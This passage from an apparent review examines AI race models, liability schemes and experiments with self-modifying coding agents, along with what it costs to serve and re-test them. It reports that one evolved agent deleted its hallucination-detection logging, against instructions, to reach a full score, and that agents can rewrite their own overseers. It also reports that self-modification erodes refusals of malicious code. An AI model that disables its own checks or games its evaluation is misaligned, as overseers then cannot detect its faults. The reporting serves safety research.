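The model's weakest assumption is that the race ends when one team finishes first. A company that comes second with a self-modifying assistant can still sell it, and the winner can lose its lead with the next version. The model fits better if the first system to improve itself would stay permanently ahead of its rivals. The model also leaves out customers and courts, because a team wins by building the AI rather than by selling it. The pressure it describes therefore applies to internal use as much as to release.

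### Firms that copy the winner

Real companies may not calculate their best move so precisely. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) restated that model and added sanctions and rewards.

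In one model, two firms develop AI over many rounds and share a small income from each round. Whoever reaches the end first takes a large prize, which the firms split if they arrive together. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm skips them and moves at a faster speed s. If an unsafe firm wins or ties for first, it has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

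When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, which leads to two thresholds for the risk p. Two unsafe firms finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn s times as much per round, but they lose it with probability p. The two firms are therefore better off both being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and because of this extra temptation, safe conduct spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

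If cutting corners makes a firm one and a half times as fast, there are three regions:

- Below a 33 per cent risk of disaster, the firms are better off racing, and they race.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, safe conduct is better for them and also spreads.

These thresholds are high because a disaster in the model wipes out only the risk-taker's own gains. This is the model's weakest assumption for AI, since "better off" refers only to the two firms and not to anyone else they might harm. The model favours speed even when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. If bystanders also suffered, safety would be the better choice for society at much lower risks, but the firms would behave the same way. The middle region, where private and public interests conflict, would therefore be wider.

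Han and colleagues then let safe firms punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher. Even when it slows both firms equally, a sanction strong enough to stop an unsafe firm gives the punishing strategy the advantage throughout the middle region. But very efficient sanctions also suppress risk-taking in the lowest region, where the firms would gain from it.

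Rewards avoid this problem. A safe firm can help another safe firm to speed up, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If a reward speeds up the recipient by 3 units and slows the giver by 1.5, the threshold given by the formula falls from 78 per cent to 44 per cent for firms that reward each other. But such firms remain rare, because a safe firm does better by accepting help and giving none. Punishment is usually more effective than reward in the middle region.

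Private regulators could impose the sanctions instead. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to a scheme in which governments license competing private regulators and AI companies must hire one. A good regulator costs more to run but can detect unsafe work and then slow the offender down.

Companies behave well when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator that is paid for each violation it finds earns little. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. This works only if the government discovers the misses itself and companies can tell a good regulator from a bad one before they decide how careful to be.

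### A disaster that nobody can sit out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do. Unlike Han's firms, the players in this race all suffer if one of them causes a disaster. The model draws on real-options theory, which treats a chance to invest as something a firm may use now or keep for later. The theory usually recommends waiting when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake is costly.

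There are two players. The leader pays a cost I to deploy, and with probability π the AGI is safe and worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so the size of D doesn't affect which is higher, and a player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). D does affect whether the leader expects to gain at all, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because letting the rival deploy would be worse.

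The table uses invented figures: a cost of $100 billion, a 90 per cent chance that the AGI is safe, and nothing for the follower. The last row includes both players' losses.

| Smallest prize at which... | Catastrophe costs each player $10tn | Catastrophe costs each player $20tn |
|---|---|---|
| a player prefers to deploy before its rival | $111bn | $111bn |
| the leader expects to gain | $1.2tn | $2.3tn |
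| the two players together expect to gain | $2.3tn | $4.6tn |

Doubling the harm, D, leaves the first row unchanged and widens the suicide region. Tan concludes that "warning shots" (serious but survivable AI disasters) will not stop a race by themselves. Such disasters may persuade everyone that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect who deploys first. A warning shot helps only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs.

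Fear of a shared catastrophe could even speed up the race. A player that thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference in safety. In the $10 trillion example, a player that believes its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 89 per cent gains $100 billion from this "saviour premium". That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the player would go ahead even if the AGI had no commercial value. The larger the feared catastrophe, the smaller the difference in safety needed to produce this result.

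The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff. The model assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and with the same risk, so waiting never prevents a catastrophe or allows time for the safety research that would raise π. If waiting sometimes meant that nobody deployed, D would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

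Tan expects recursive self-improvement to make the value of AGI more volatile, but volatility does not appear in the thresholds. The important assumption is that the follower gets almost nothing. That is plausible if the first AGI gives its owner a growing lead, but not for an ordinary product launch.

### Machines that make more of themselves

Markets can produce dangerous systems even without a race. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe a competitive economy in which machines build other machines and no firm is racing for a prize. Each machine contains software that divides its output between new machines and goods for people, and the machine copies that software into every machine it builds. In an efficient economy, each machine builds one replacement and puts the rest of its output into goods.

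Suppose an error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. If buyers can see exactly what its software does, the market can contain the problem. Buyers pay nothing for such machines, so firms that own them have no reason to give them the electricity they need to multiply. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, people still control the power supply in this model but don't know which machines to unplug, so the new kind gets the same electricity as the others and outgrows them.

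Ely and Szentes find that when buyers see a noisy measure of how many machines each machine has made, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. Surprisingly, this holds even when the measure is very accurate but not perfect.

To see why, suppose readings can be wrong by up to 10 per cent, large errors are rarer than small ones, and buyers scrap any machine whose reading is too high for a normal machine. A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies might get caught 12.5 per cent of the time, so its line dies out. One that makes 1 per cent too many might get caught only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its line grows by about half a per cent per generation. Monitoring therefore removes machines that make many extra copies but leaves those that make a few, and their descendants can then make slightly more.

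The result depends on the proof's assumption that measurement errors become vanishingly rare towards the edge of their range. If all errors up to 10 per cent were equally likely, the machine with 1 per cent too many copies would get caught 5 per cent of the time, and its lineage would shrink. So the claim that any imperfection leads to catastrophe is too strong, although small, inconspicuous deviations do have an advantage.

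A more important assumption is that people cannot replace the machines' software. A company that installs a tested master copy in each new machine breaks the line of inheritance, and most software companies work roughly this way. The line continues when a product passes its own changes on to later copies. In terms of the domestication debate, the firms in this economy still choose which machines to buy and run, but they fail as breeders because they cannot see the trait that matters.

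### Liability for a firm that cannot pay

Making firms liable for more kinds of harm does not deter them if they are already judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages they would owe under existing law. The firm in the opening example already loses all its assets. Reformers have to make the risk costly to the firm before a disaster happens, or hold liable someone else who can pay.

Compulsory insurance does both. If the firm in the example had to insure itself for $1 trillion, a fair premium at a 1 per cent risk would be $10 billion, which would cancel its gain. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the system and charge less for a safer one. But an insurer can't pay claims beyond its own capital either, and there are few past disasters to estimate the risk from. Self-modification makes pricing harder still, because the system may have changed within a month of the insurer's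 assessment.

Another remedy is to impose punitive damages for near misses, set far above the harm done to reflect the disaster that could have happened. Suppose there are twenty near misses for every disaster with the same cause, so the firm in the example has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss. A $50 billion penalty, which the firm could afford, would raise its expected costs by $10 billion, to about $11 billion. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, the penalty would be 500 times the harm, so courts would need a rule that based penalties on the danger as well as the damage.

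This works only if near misses usually come first and someone outside the firm finds out about them. Large penalties give the firm a strong reason to hide near misses, which is easiest when they happen inside the company and leave no injured customer to sue.

Tan proposes that developers post money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Because they lose the money whether or not a catastrophe follows, the penalty can deter deployment even when the catastrophe would destroy the courts. A firm also cannot move the money out of reach beforehand. Aligning a race with the two players' joint interests would take 2D, where D is each player's loss, or $20 trillion in the example where each loses $10 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post this much and argues that smaller sums would still help.

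The formula assumes that the developer pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal the developer would lose the money after any uncertified deployment. A penalty that is sure to be imposed can be much smaller. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a sure loss of $2 trillion would have the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 trillion. Even $2 trillion is an enormous sum, and it would be higher if it counted harm to everyone rather than to only two players.

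Even a large bond may fail when the winner takes everything, because a developer may be willing to forfeit it to win. Tan therefore combines the bond with prize-sharing through a "windfall clause", an agreement to distribute the profits from AGI. In the same example, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the prize. A 30 per cent share would raise the threshold for deploying first only from $111 billion to $278 billion, far below the $2.3 trillion at which the two players together expect to gain.

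### When the same models predict restraint

None of the four main models is fitted to data. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies, the speed a company gains by cutting corners, or the chance of a catastrophe. The percentages above follow from assumed parameter values, so they show which way a change shifts behaviour, not how likely any company is to release a dangerous system.

All the racing models allow for restraint under some conditions. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams have no information about capabilities, every team chooses full safety if skill matters enough compared with corner-cutting, there are few teams, and they don't mind losing to each other too much. Companies could bring this about by merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the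 risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

In the model by Han and colleagues, a high risk to the firm itself also produces restraint, but in Tan's model a shared risk does not necessarily do so. Tan discusses an opposing 2025 result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They also model a two-player AGI race, but find that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose whether to start racing, while his are already racing and expect the rival to continue.

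Which model applies depends more on a company's beliefs about its rivals than on the date. The RAND model applies if the company expects rivals to match its restraint, even if it has been racing for years, while Tan's applies if it expects them to go ahead regardless.

Slower races also help. In the model by Han and colleagues, the wide conflict between private and shared interests appears when the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. Removing the prize from their payoff table, with the market worth 4 units per round and safety costing 1, narrows the region of conflict from 33–78 per cent to 50–64 per cent. A company that earns a steady income from successive products has more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from reaching any one milestone first. If self-improvement made one milestone decisive, that reason for caution would disappear.

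Monitoring can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are. If a company can verify that its rival is years behind, it can take its time. But Tan warns that near the end of a race, a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind.

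Sanctions also depend on someone seeing the unsafe conduct. If a company uses a self-modifying system only to build its next model, rivals may notice that the company is working faster but not know which precautions it skipped.

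## Experiments with systems that rewrite themselves

A company deciding whether to sell a self-modifying system would want to know how much the system gains by changing itself and what faults the changes introduce. The economic models have to rely on assumptions about both. Since 2025, several research groups have built systems that rewrite their own code, instructions or weights, and have measured them before and after the changes.

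### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one simple coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built that agent around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file at a time. The program then repeated five steps:

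1. **Archive.** The program keeps every earlier agent that still works, however badly it scored.
2. **Choice of parent.** It draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
3. **Self-edit.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code.
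4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. If it can still edit code it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
5. **Retention.** If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. About half of them did.

In the second step, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

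w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent with no offspring that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that solves a fifth. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, almost the same as the weaker agent's. The retention rule lets weak agents stay, so most of the selection happens in the choice of parent. Some weak agents turn out to be useful, and the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored lower than their own parents.

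Zhang and colleagues set the selection criterion by choosing the benchmark, the formula and the retention rule. Boudry counts the system as breeding because the agents could not edit any of these.

### What the changes were worth

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The highest-scoring agent had learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also tried again if its first answer was empty or changed only the tests. One run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

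Much of the gain came without agents improving their own ability to improve. When the original agent made all the edits, the best result was 39 per cent, for about $10,000. Letting the improved agents do the editing raised the result by 11 percentage points and the cost by $12,000. People had already written an agent that did as well: OpenHands, which anyone could download, solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model.

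The gain also varied with the model inside the agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved code 59.5. Gains were smaller on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. An agent that evolved around OpenAI's o3-mini went from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but the same evolved code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0 to 33.3. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but a gain of 1.3 points could easily be noise. A seller that replaces the underlying model could see the benefit grow or nearly vanish.

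Even if the gain were large, a company would have little reason to sell the loop itself. It could run the loop in-house and sell only the best agent, with its code fixed, so it would have only one version to test and be responsible for.

### Gaming the measure

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault that any customer would complain about. When its input grew very long, Claude sometimes made up a test run with passing results instead of running the tests. The researchers made the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had faked a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this.

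One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another scored the full 2 points after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent test results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. They found this case by inspecting the agent's changes. A company that chose its product by score alone would have released the cheating agent instead of the honest one and lost its means of noticing the fault.

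### Other systems that change their code or weights

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system, SICA, in which the best version so far writes the next one. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total. The average cost per task fell from $1.91 to $1.70.

SICA's selection criterion gives half its weight to accuracy, a quarter to cost, a quarter to speed and none to safety. By that formula, saving 60 seconds on each task makes up for a 10-point fall in accuracy. An overseer model checks every 30 seconds whether the agent has got stuck or strayed from its task, and can stop it. But the overseer is part of the code that SICA may rewrite.

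Progress was also uneven. SICA solved 44 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks at iteration 12, 27 per cent at iteration 13 and 53 per cent at iteration 14. With only 50 tasks, some of this variation is chance. In a laboratory a bad iteration does little harm, because the next one starts from the best version so far. If a product updated itself this way on customers' computers, the customers would have to work with a version like iteration 13 until another replaced it.

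*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that as SEAL, the model that writes its own training material, learned a series of new passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network already knew. A support assistant built this way might learn this month's returns policy and get worse at explaining the warranty. SEAL's developers had not trained it to retain old knowledge, and suggest that it could write test questions about each passage while the passage is still in its input. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each change for forgetting and rejects or scales down those that cause too much.

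Several newer systems try to choose better parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do because, as *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains, an agent's benchmark score does not always match its potential for further improvement. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect measure of this kind would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, they can only estimate it from descendants they have already built and tested. If score and potential do differ, the best agent to sell may not be the best one to build on, and a company would have a reason to keep the latter in-house.

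*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further and lets the agent edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several domains. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, humans still wrote the rule for choosing parent agents, and the paper claims only that the design could "in principle" lead to improvement that speeds itself up.

Of these systems, Live-SWE-Agent is the closest to a product that changes while the customer uses it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first software agent to evolve continuously while it works, mainly by making itself new tools. A company that froze the agent before selling it would not get the same benefit, because the agent changes in response to the job at hand. The company could still discard the new tools after each job so that no changes carried over to the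 next.

### Safety lost along the way

An agent can get better at its work while getting worse at refusing harmful requests. Shao and colleagues, who described the refund agent, tested for this in systems that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). Where they could, they ran the same safety test before and after the changes.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
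|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests, four models | 64–71% | 57–64% |
| Weights | Refusals to write malicious code, two coding models | 31–33% | 1–5% |
| Weights | Unsafe actions completed by a computer-use agent | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Malicious coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
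| Workflow | Malicious coding requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The models in the first two rows trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems, and nobody gave them harmful examples. After practising on tasks of increasing difficulty, the computer-use agent fell for phishing websites in 71 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent. Its results got worse in eight of the test's ten risk categories and improved in only one, which involved the reCAPTCHA checks that websites use to keep out bots.

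In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench and wrote down the strategies that worked. With access to those notes, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. In the workflow experiment, the optimised procedure produced three answers and selected one. It tended to select the most detailed answer, so it favoured code that actually contacted an attacker's server over code that only simulated doing so.

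The tool experiments did not measure how agents behaved beforehand, so they show poor judgment at one moment rather than a decline over time. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents made a tool for a harmless job and then faced a riskier job where they could reuse it. Across eight models, they acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7 per cent of the time, which is a serious weakness in an agent that collects its own tools.

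The before-and-after comparisons also have weaknesses. The two coding models initially refused only about a third of malicious requests, so they were far from safe commercial products. The memory experiment compared an agent with notes to one without, so some of the fall in refusals may come from giving the model any long passage of coding advice, rather than from what the agent had learned. A control with notes written by a person would help separate these two effects.

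The speed of a decline in safety matters to a seller as much as its size. In the models that retrained themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. In a simulated customer-service agent, it collapsed at round 60, shortly after the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Safety had held steady for dozens of rounds before that, so a company that tested the agent at round 50 would have had no warning.

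Simple remedies recovered part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, well short of the original 99.4. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64 at the start. A warning to check software projects before using them had a much larger effect, raising one model's refusals from 7 to 69 per cent, but the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

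### What it would take to guarantee learning

Passing a test is good evidence about future performance only if the system could not have passed by memorising. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, worked out when self-modification means that passing a test is no longer good evidence.

Their example is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labelling of 20 points, even one decided by coin tosses, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the program will classify the next one correctly. Adding a degree never makes the best fit to past data worse. If the program's own standard of success keeps rewarding these additions, it will go on adding degrees until its success on past data no longer helps predict its success on new data.

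One measure of the capacity of a family of predictors is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. In standard learning theory, if this capacity is limited, a learner with enough examples will get close to the best predictor in its family, whatever the data look like. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the whole set of predictors it could ever reach has a fixed limit on its capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because many families with limited capacity can together have unlimited capacity.

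One proposed rule accepts a change only if the new version meets two conditions. It must beat the current version on separate test data by a clear margin, and it must belong to a family whose capacity was capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement. The first condition can require a lot of test data, because the part of the margin that allows for chance shrinks only with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

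The rule also fails if the system can edit the gates. An agent optimized for a higher score has an incentive to loosen them, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. The same incentive applies to SICA's editable overseer.

This result concerns guarantees, so a system that breaks the cap will not necessarily fail. It also assumes that the source of the data never changes, but customers do change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. People correct a model with a finite number of examples, and if the model's capacity keeps growing, those corrections may stop carrying over to new situations. No experiment has yet shown this in a self-modifying agent on the market, but if it happened, a seller could lose the ability to fix its product.

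### Whether the loops level off

If self-improvement soon stalls, a company gains little by leaving it switched on. There is good evidence that simple loops do stall. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the version with a fixed editor made early gains that quickly tapered off. A version that kept only its latest agent reached only 23 per cent, because one bad edit spoiled everything built on it. A version that always built on the top scorer reached 39.7 per cent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points to another cause of stagnation, a judge that consistently favours familiar edits and so suppresses unusual ones.

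Better code around a model also cannot add much where the model already does well alone. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, it barely improved. It averaged 76 per cent, while o3-mini, one of the models it uses, scored 87 per cent in mathematics and 79 per cent in science by itself. The researchers suspect that some of the added code interrupted the model's own reasoning.

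The full Darwin Gödel Machine is the best evidence on the other side. Its best agent appeared after iteration 56 of 80, so it had not stalled early. Modifying themselves also seems to have made the agents better at it. About 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent did all the editing. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

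The two-gate rule also limits how many changes a system can accept. Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best predictor under its cap has an error rate of 10 per cent, and each accepted change must remove at least 2 percentage points. It can then accept at most ten changes. To improve further it needs more data and a higher cap, so a system that keeps the guarantee will improve in stages, with someone deciding when to start the next.

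Loops that change only the code around a fixed model probably stop improving at a level of performance that depends on the model. The evolved agent did better when it was moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that a better model can raise that level. These experiments cannot show how far a loop would go if it also built the next model. Zhang and colleagues left out that step because training a model takes so much computing, and the evidence on it comes mainly from AI companies' own figures.

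### From the sandbox to the customer

The coding experiments had an answer key, which most customers lack. After each failure, the model that proposed improvements to the Darwin Gödel Machine could read the benchmark's private tests. A deployed agent would often have to learn instead from ratings or sales, the signals that misled the refund agent.

The experiments were also too small to reveal uncommon dangers. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated, but only about 41 of the 80 agents in the main run worked. Even if 7 per cent of such agents were harmful, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none in a batch of 41. No one in that experiment tried to corrupt the process, either. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that a tampered benchmark can cause a self-improving agent to write insecure code on later,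 unrelated tasks.

Laboratory results may also make a release look more dangerous than it would be, because a careful company would add protections that the experiments left out. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, running safety tests before a change goes live, keeping a safe version to restore, and having a person review any change to the agent's goals. They offer these measures as a starting point and did not test how much harm they would prevent. Each measure would slow the product's adaptation, which is the feature the company would be selling.

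A company could test the commercial case directly by giving some customers the best agent with its code fixed and others the same agent still able to change its own code. After a year, it could compare the work completed, the complaints and the cost of fixing mistakes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Robeyns and colleagues attempted this, and Zhang's group deliberately kept its evolved agents out of real software projects.

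## What self-modification costs to build, serve and re-test

An agent that can change itself costs a company more to sell than the same agent frozen. The company has to pay to generate and try out candidate changes (search), run copies that no longer match one another (serving), and check that the latest version still works safely (re-testing). Each cost depends largely on what the agent changes, so cost can rule out one kind of self-modification and barely affect another.

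### Search

The cost of the search grows with the number of variants tried, because a failed variant costs about as much to build and test as a successful one. The $22,000 Darwin Gödel Machine run averaged about $275 per attempt, including the attempts that failed, which were about half of the total.

Testing can cost more than building. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a review of published testing costs, gives the example of Pythia, a set of 16 language models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each during training. Testing all 2,464 snapshots could cost more than training the models did. The difference is larger for The Well, a benchmark made of scientific simulations. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor used for AI. Testing a new design takes 80 of these training runs and costs about $2,400, so a search through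 80 designs would cost about $192,000.

A company can save money by giving every variant a cheap test and only the promising ones the full test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It can also sometimes look up results that already exist. NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 processor-years to train neural-network designs and recorded the results in a table, so that anyone comparing search methods could look up a score instead of training a network. The table only helps while a search stays within those designs, and an open-ended search is supposed to go beyond them.

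The cost also depends on the number of searches. If a company runs one $22,000 search and sells the result to 10,000 customers, the search costs $2.20 per customer. If each customer's copy runs its own search, the total is $220 million. Cost therefore does little to deter a company from searching in-house, but it is a good reason not to sell copies that run their own searches, unless each step costs as little as writing a note after a job.

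### Serving many versions at once

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the model's weights, which takes so long that it could do the arithmetic for many users in the meantime. Providers therefore answer many requests together, reading the weights once for all of them. This batching works only if all the requests use the same weights.

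Retraining the whole model for each customer would lose this advantage. *CaraServe* (2024) points out that serving n models retrained this way requires n full copies, which wastes memory and opportunities to batch requests. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, so five copies nearly fill an 80-gigabyte GPU.

Adapters avoid most of this cost. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a large model without altering it. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adjustment to a table of weights W is the product of two much thinner tables, A and B. If x is the input, the adjusted output is

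x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

The provider can batch xW, which takes most of the computation, because W is the same for every customer and only the adapter, AB, differs. In a 7-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open model, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A small adapter for it has 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built S-LoRA, a system that keeps thousands of adapters in a computer's ordinary memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests use. The table shows how many requests per second S-LoRA and two simpler arrangements could each answer on one GPU.

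| Different versions served | S-LoRA | A full model copy for each version | One model that swaps adapters between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

With five versions, running separate copies of the model handled a quarter as many requests as S-LoRA, so each answer would cost about four times as much. Going from five adapters to 2,000 reduced S-LoRA's throughput by 5 per cent, because the number of adapters in use at any moment hardly changed. In *LoRA Land* (2024), a public demonstration served 25 customised models to thousands of users from one GPU.

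Serving adapters might be harder in a self-modifying product than it was in these tests. The simulated customers used some adapters far more than others, and nobody retrained an adapter during the test. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that mixing adapters of different sizes can severely slow a shared service, though the system it describes handled up to twice as many requests as earlier ones, or used as few as half the GPUs. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so a company that replaces its main model would have to retrain every customer's adapter.

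### Editing the instructions instead

An agent that edits only its memory or instructions doesn't change the model's weights, so the provider can still batch its requests with other users'. But the edits can interfere with prompt caching. A model processes its whole prompt, including its standing instructions, before it answers. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored results for that text and charge less. A change near the beginning means the model has to process everything after that point again.

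Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much money prompt caching saves. They gave research agents 10,000 tokens of instructions and had them answer difficult questions by searching the web, with 40 sessions for each model and setting. In the baseline, a random code at the start of the prompt prevented any reuse of cached text. Caching cut the cost by 79 to 81 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 28 to 41 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

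An agent that rewrote its first line before every step would be like that baseline, and on Claude it would cost nearly five times as much to run as an agent with stable instructions. But when Lumer and colleagues put the random code at the end of the instructions instead, the saving on Claude was 78.5 per cent, slightly more than when they let the provider cache the whole conversation. A developer can therefore avoid most of the extra cost by putting the fixed instructions first and the agent's changing notes last. This would work less well if the notes grew much longer than the fixed instructions.

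The cost also depends on how often the agent edits itself. Providers delete stored prompts after five minutes to a day anyway, so revising the instructions once a night, as one copy of OpenClaw reportedly did, adds little more than the cost of one extra full reading of the prompt. An agent that keeps inventing tools could cost more to run, because tool descriptions are part of the prompt and changing them can invalidate the cache. Retraining an adapter would normally invalidate it too, since the stored results depend on the weights that produced them.

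Scaffold code runs on ordinary processors, so each customer can have a different version without affecting the weights. The scaffold can still change the cost a great deal, because it determines how often the agent calls the model and how much text it sends. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a comparison in which agent set-ups differed 33-fold in cost on identical tasks. A self-editing scaffold could raise or lower the cost. SICA's cost fell slightly, but lower cost raised its score.

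Serving costs therefore strongly deter only retraining a full model for each customer. Adapters make it affordable to serve customers different weights. An agent that edits its notes or scaffold keeps almost all the savings from batching, and most of the savings from caching if its prompt is laid out sensibly.

### Re-testing

A test result applies only to the version tested, so an agent that changes every day needs many more tests than one that changes every quarter. PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and another model grades the results, gives an idea of the expense. Running the agent costs about $8,000 and grading about $1,300, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total at about $9,500. PaperBench measures research skill rather than safety, but a thorough safety test of an agent that does long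 jobs would involve similar work.

| Test | Once | Four times a year | 365 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper variant that doesn't run the code | $4,200 | $16,800 | $1.5 million |
| Full PaperBench | $9,500 | $38,000 | $3.5 million |
| Full PaperBench, repeated eight times | $76,000 | $304,000 | $27.7 million |

Repeating the tests matters because agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent's success rate can fall from 60 per cent on a single attempt to 25 per cent if it must succeed eight times in a row. A company that ran the test only once would think its agent much more reliable than it is.

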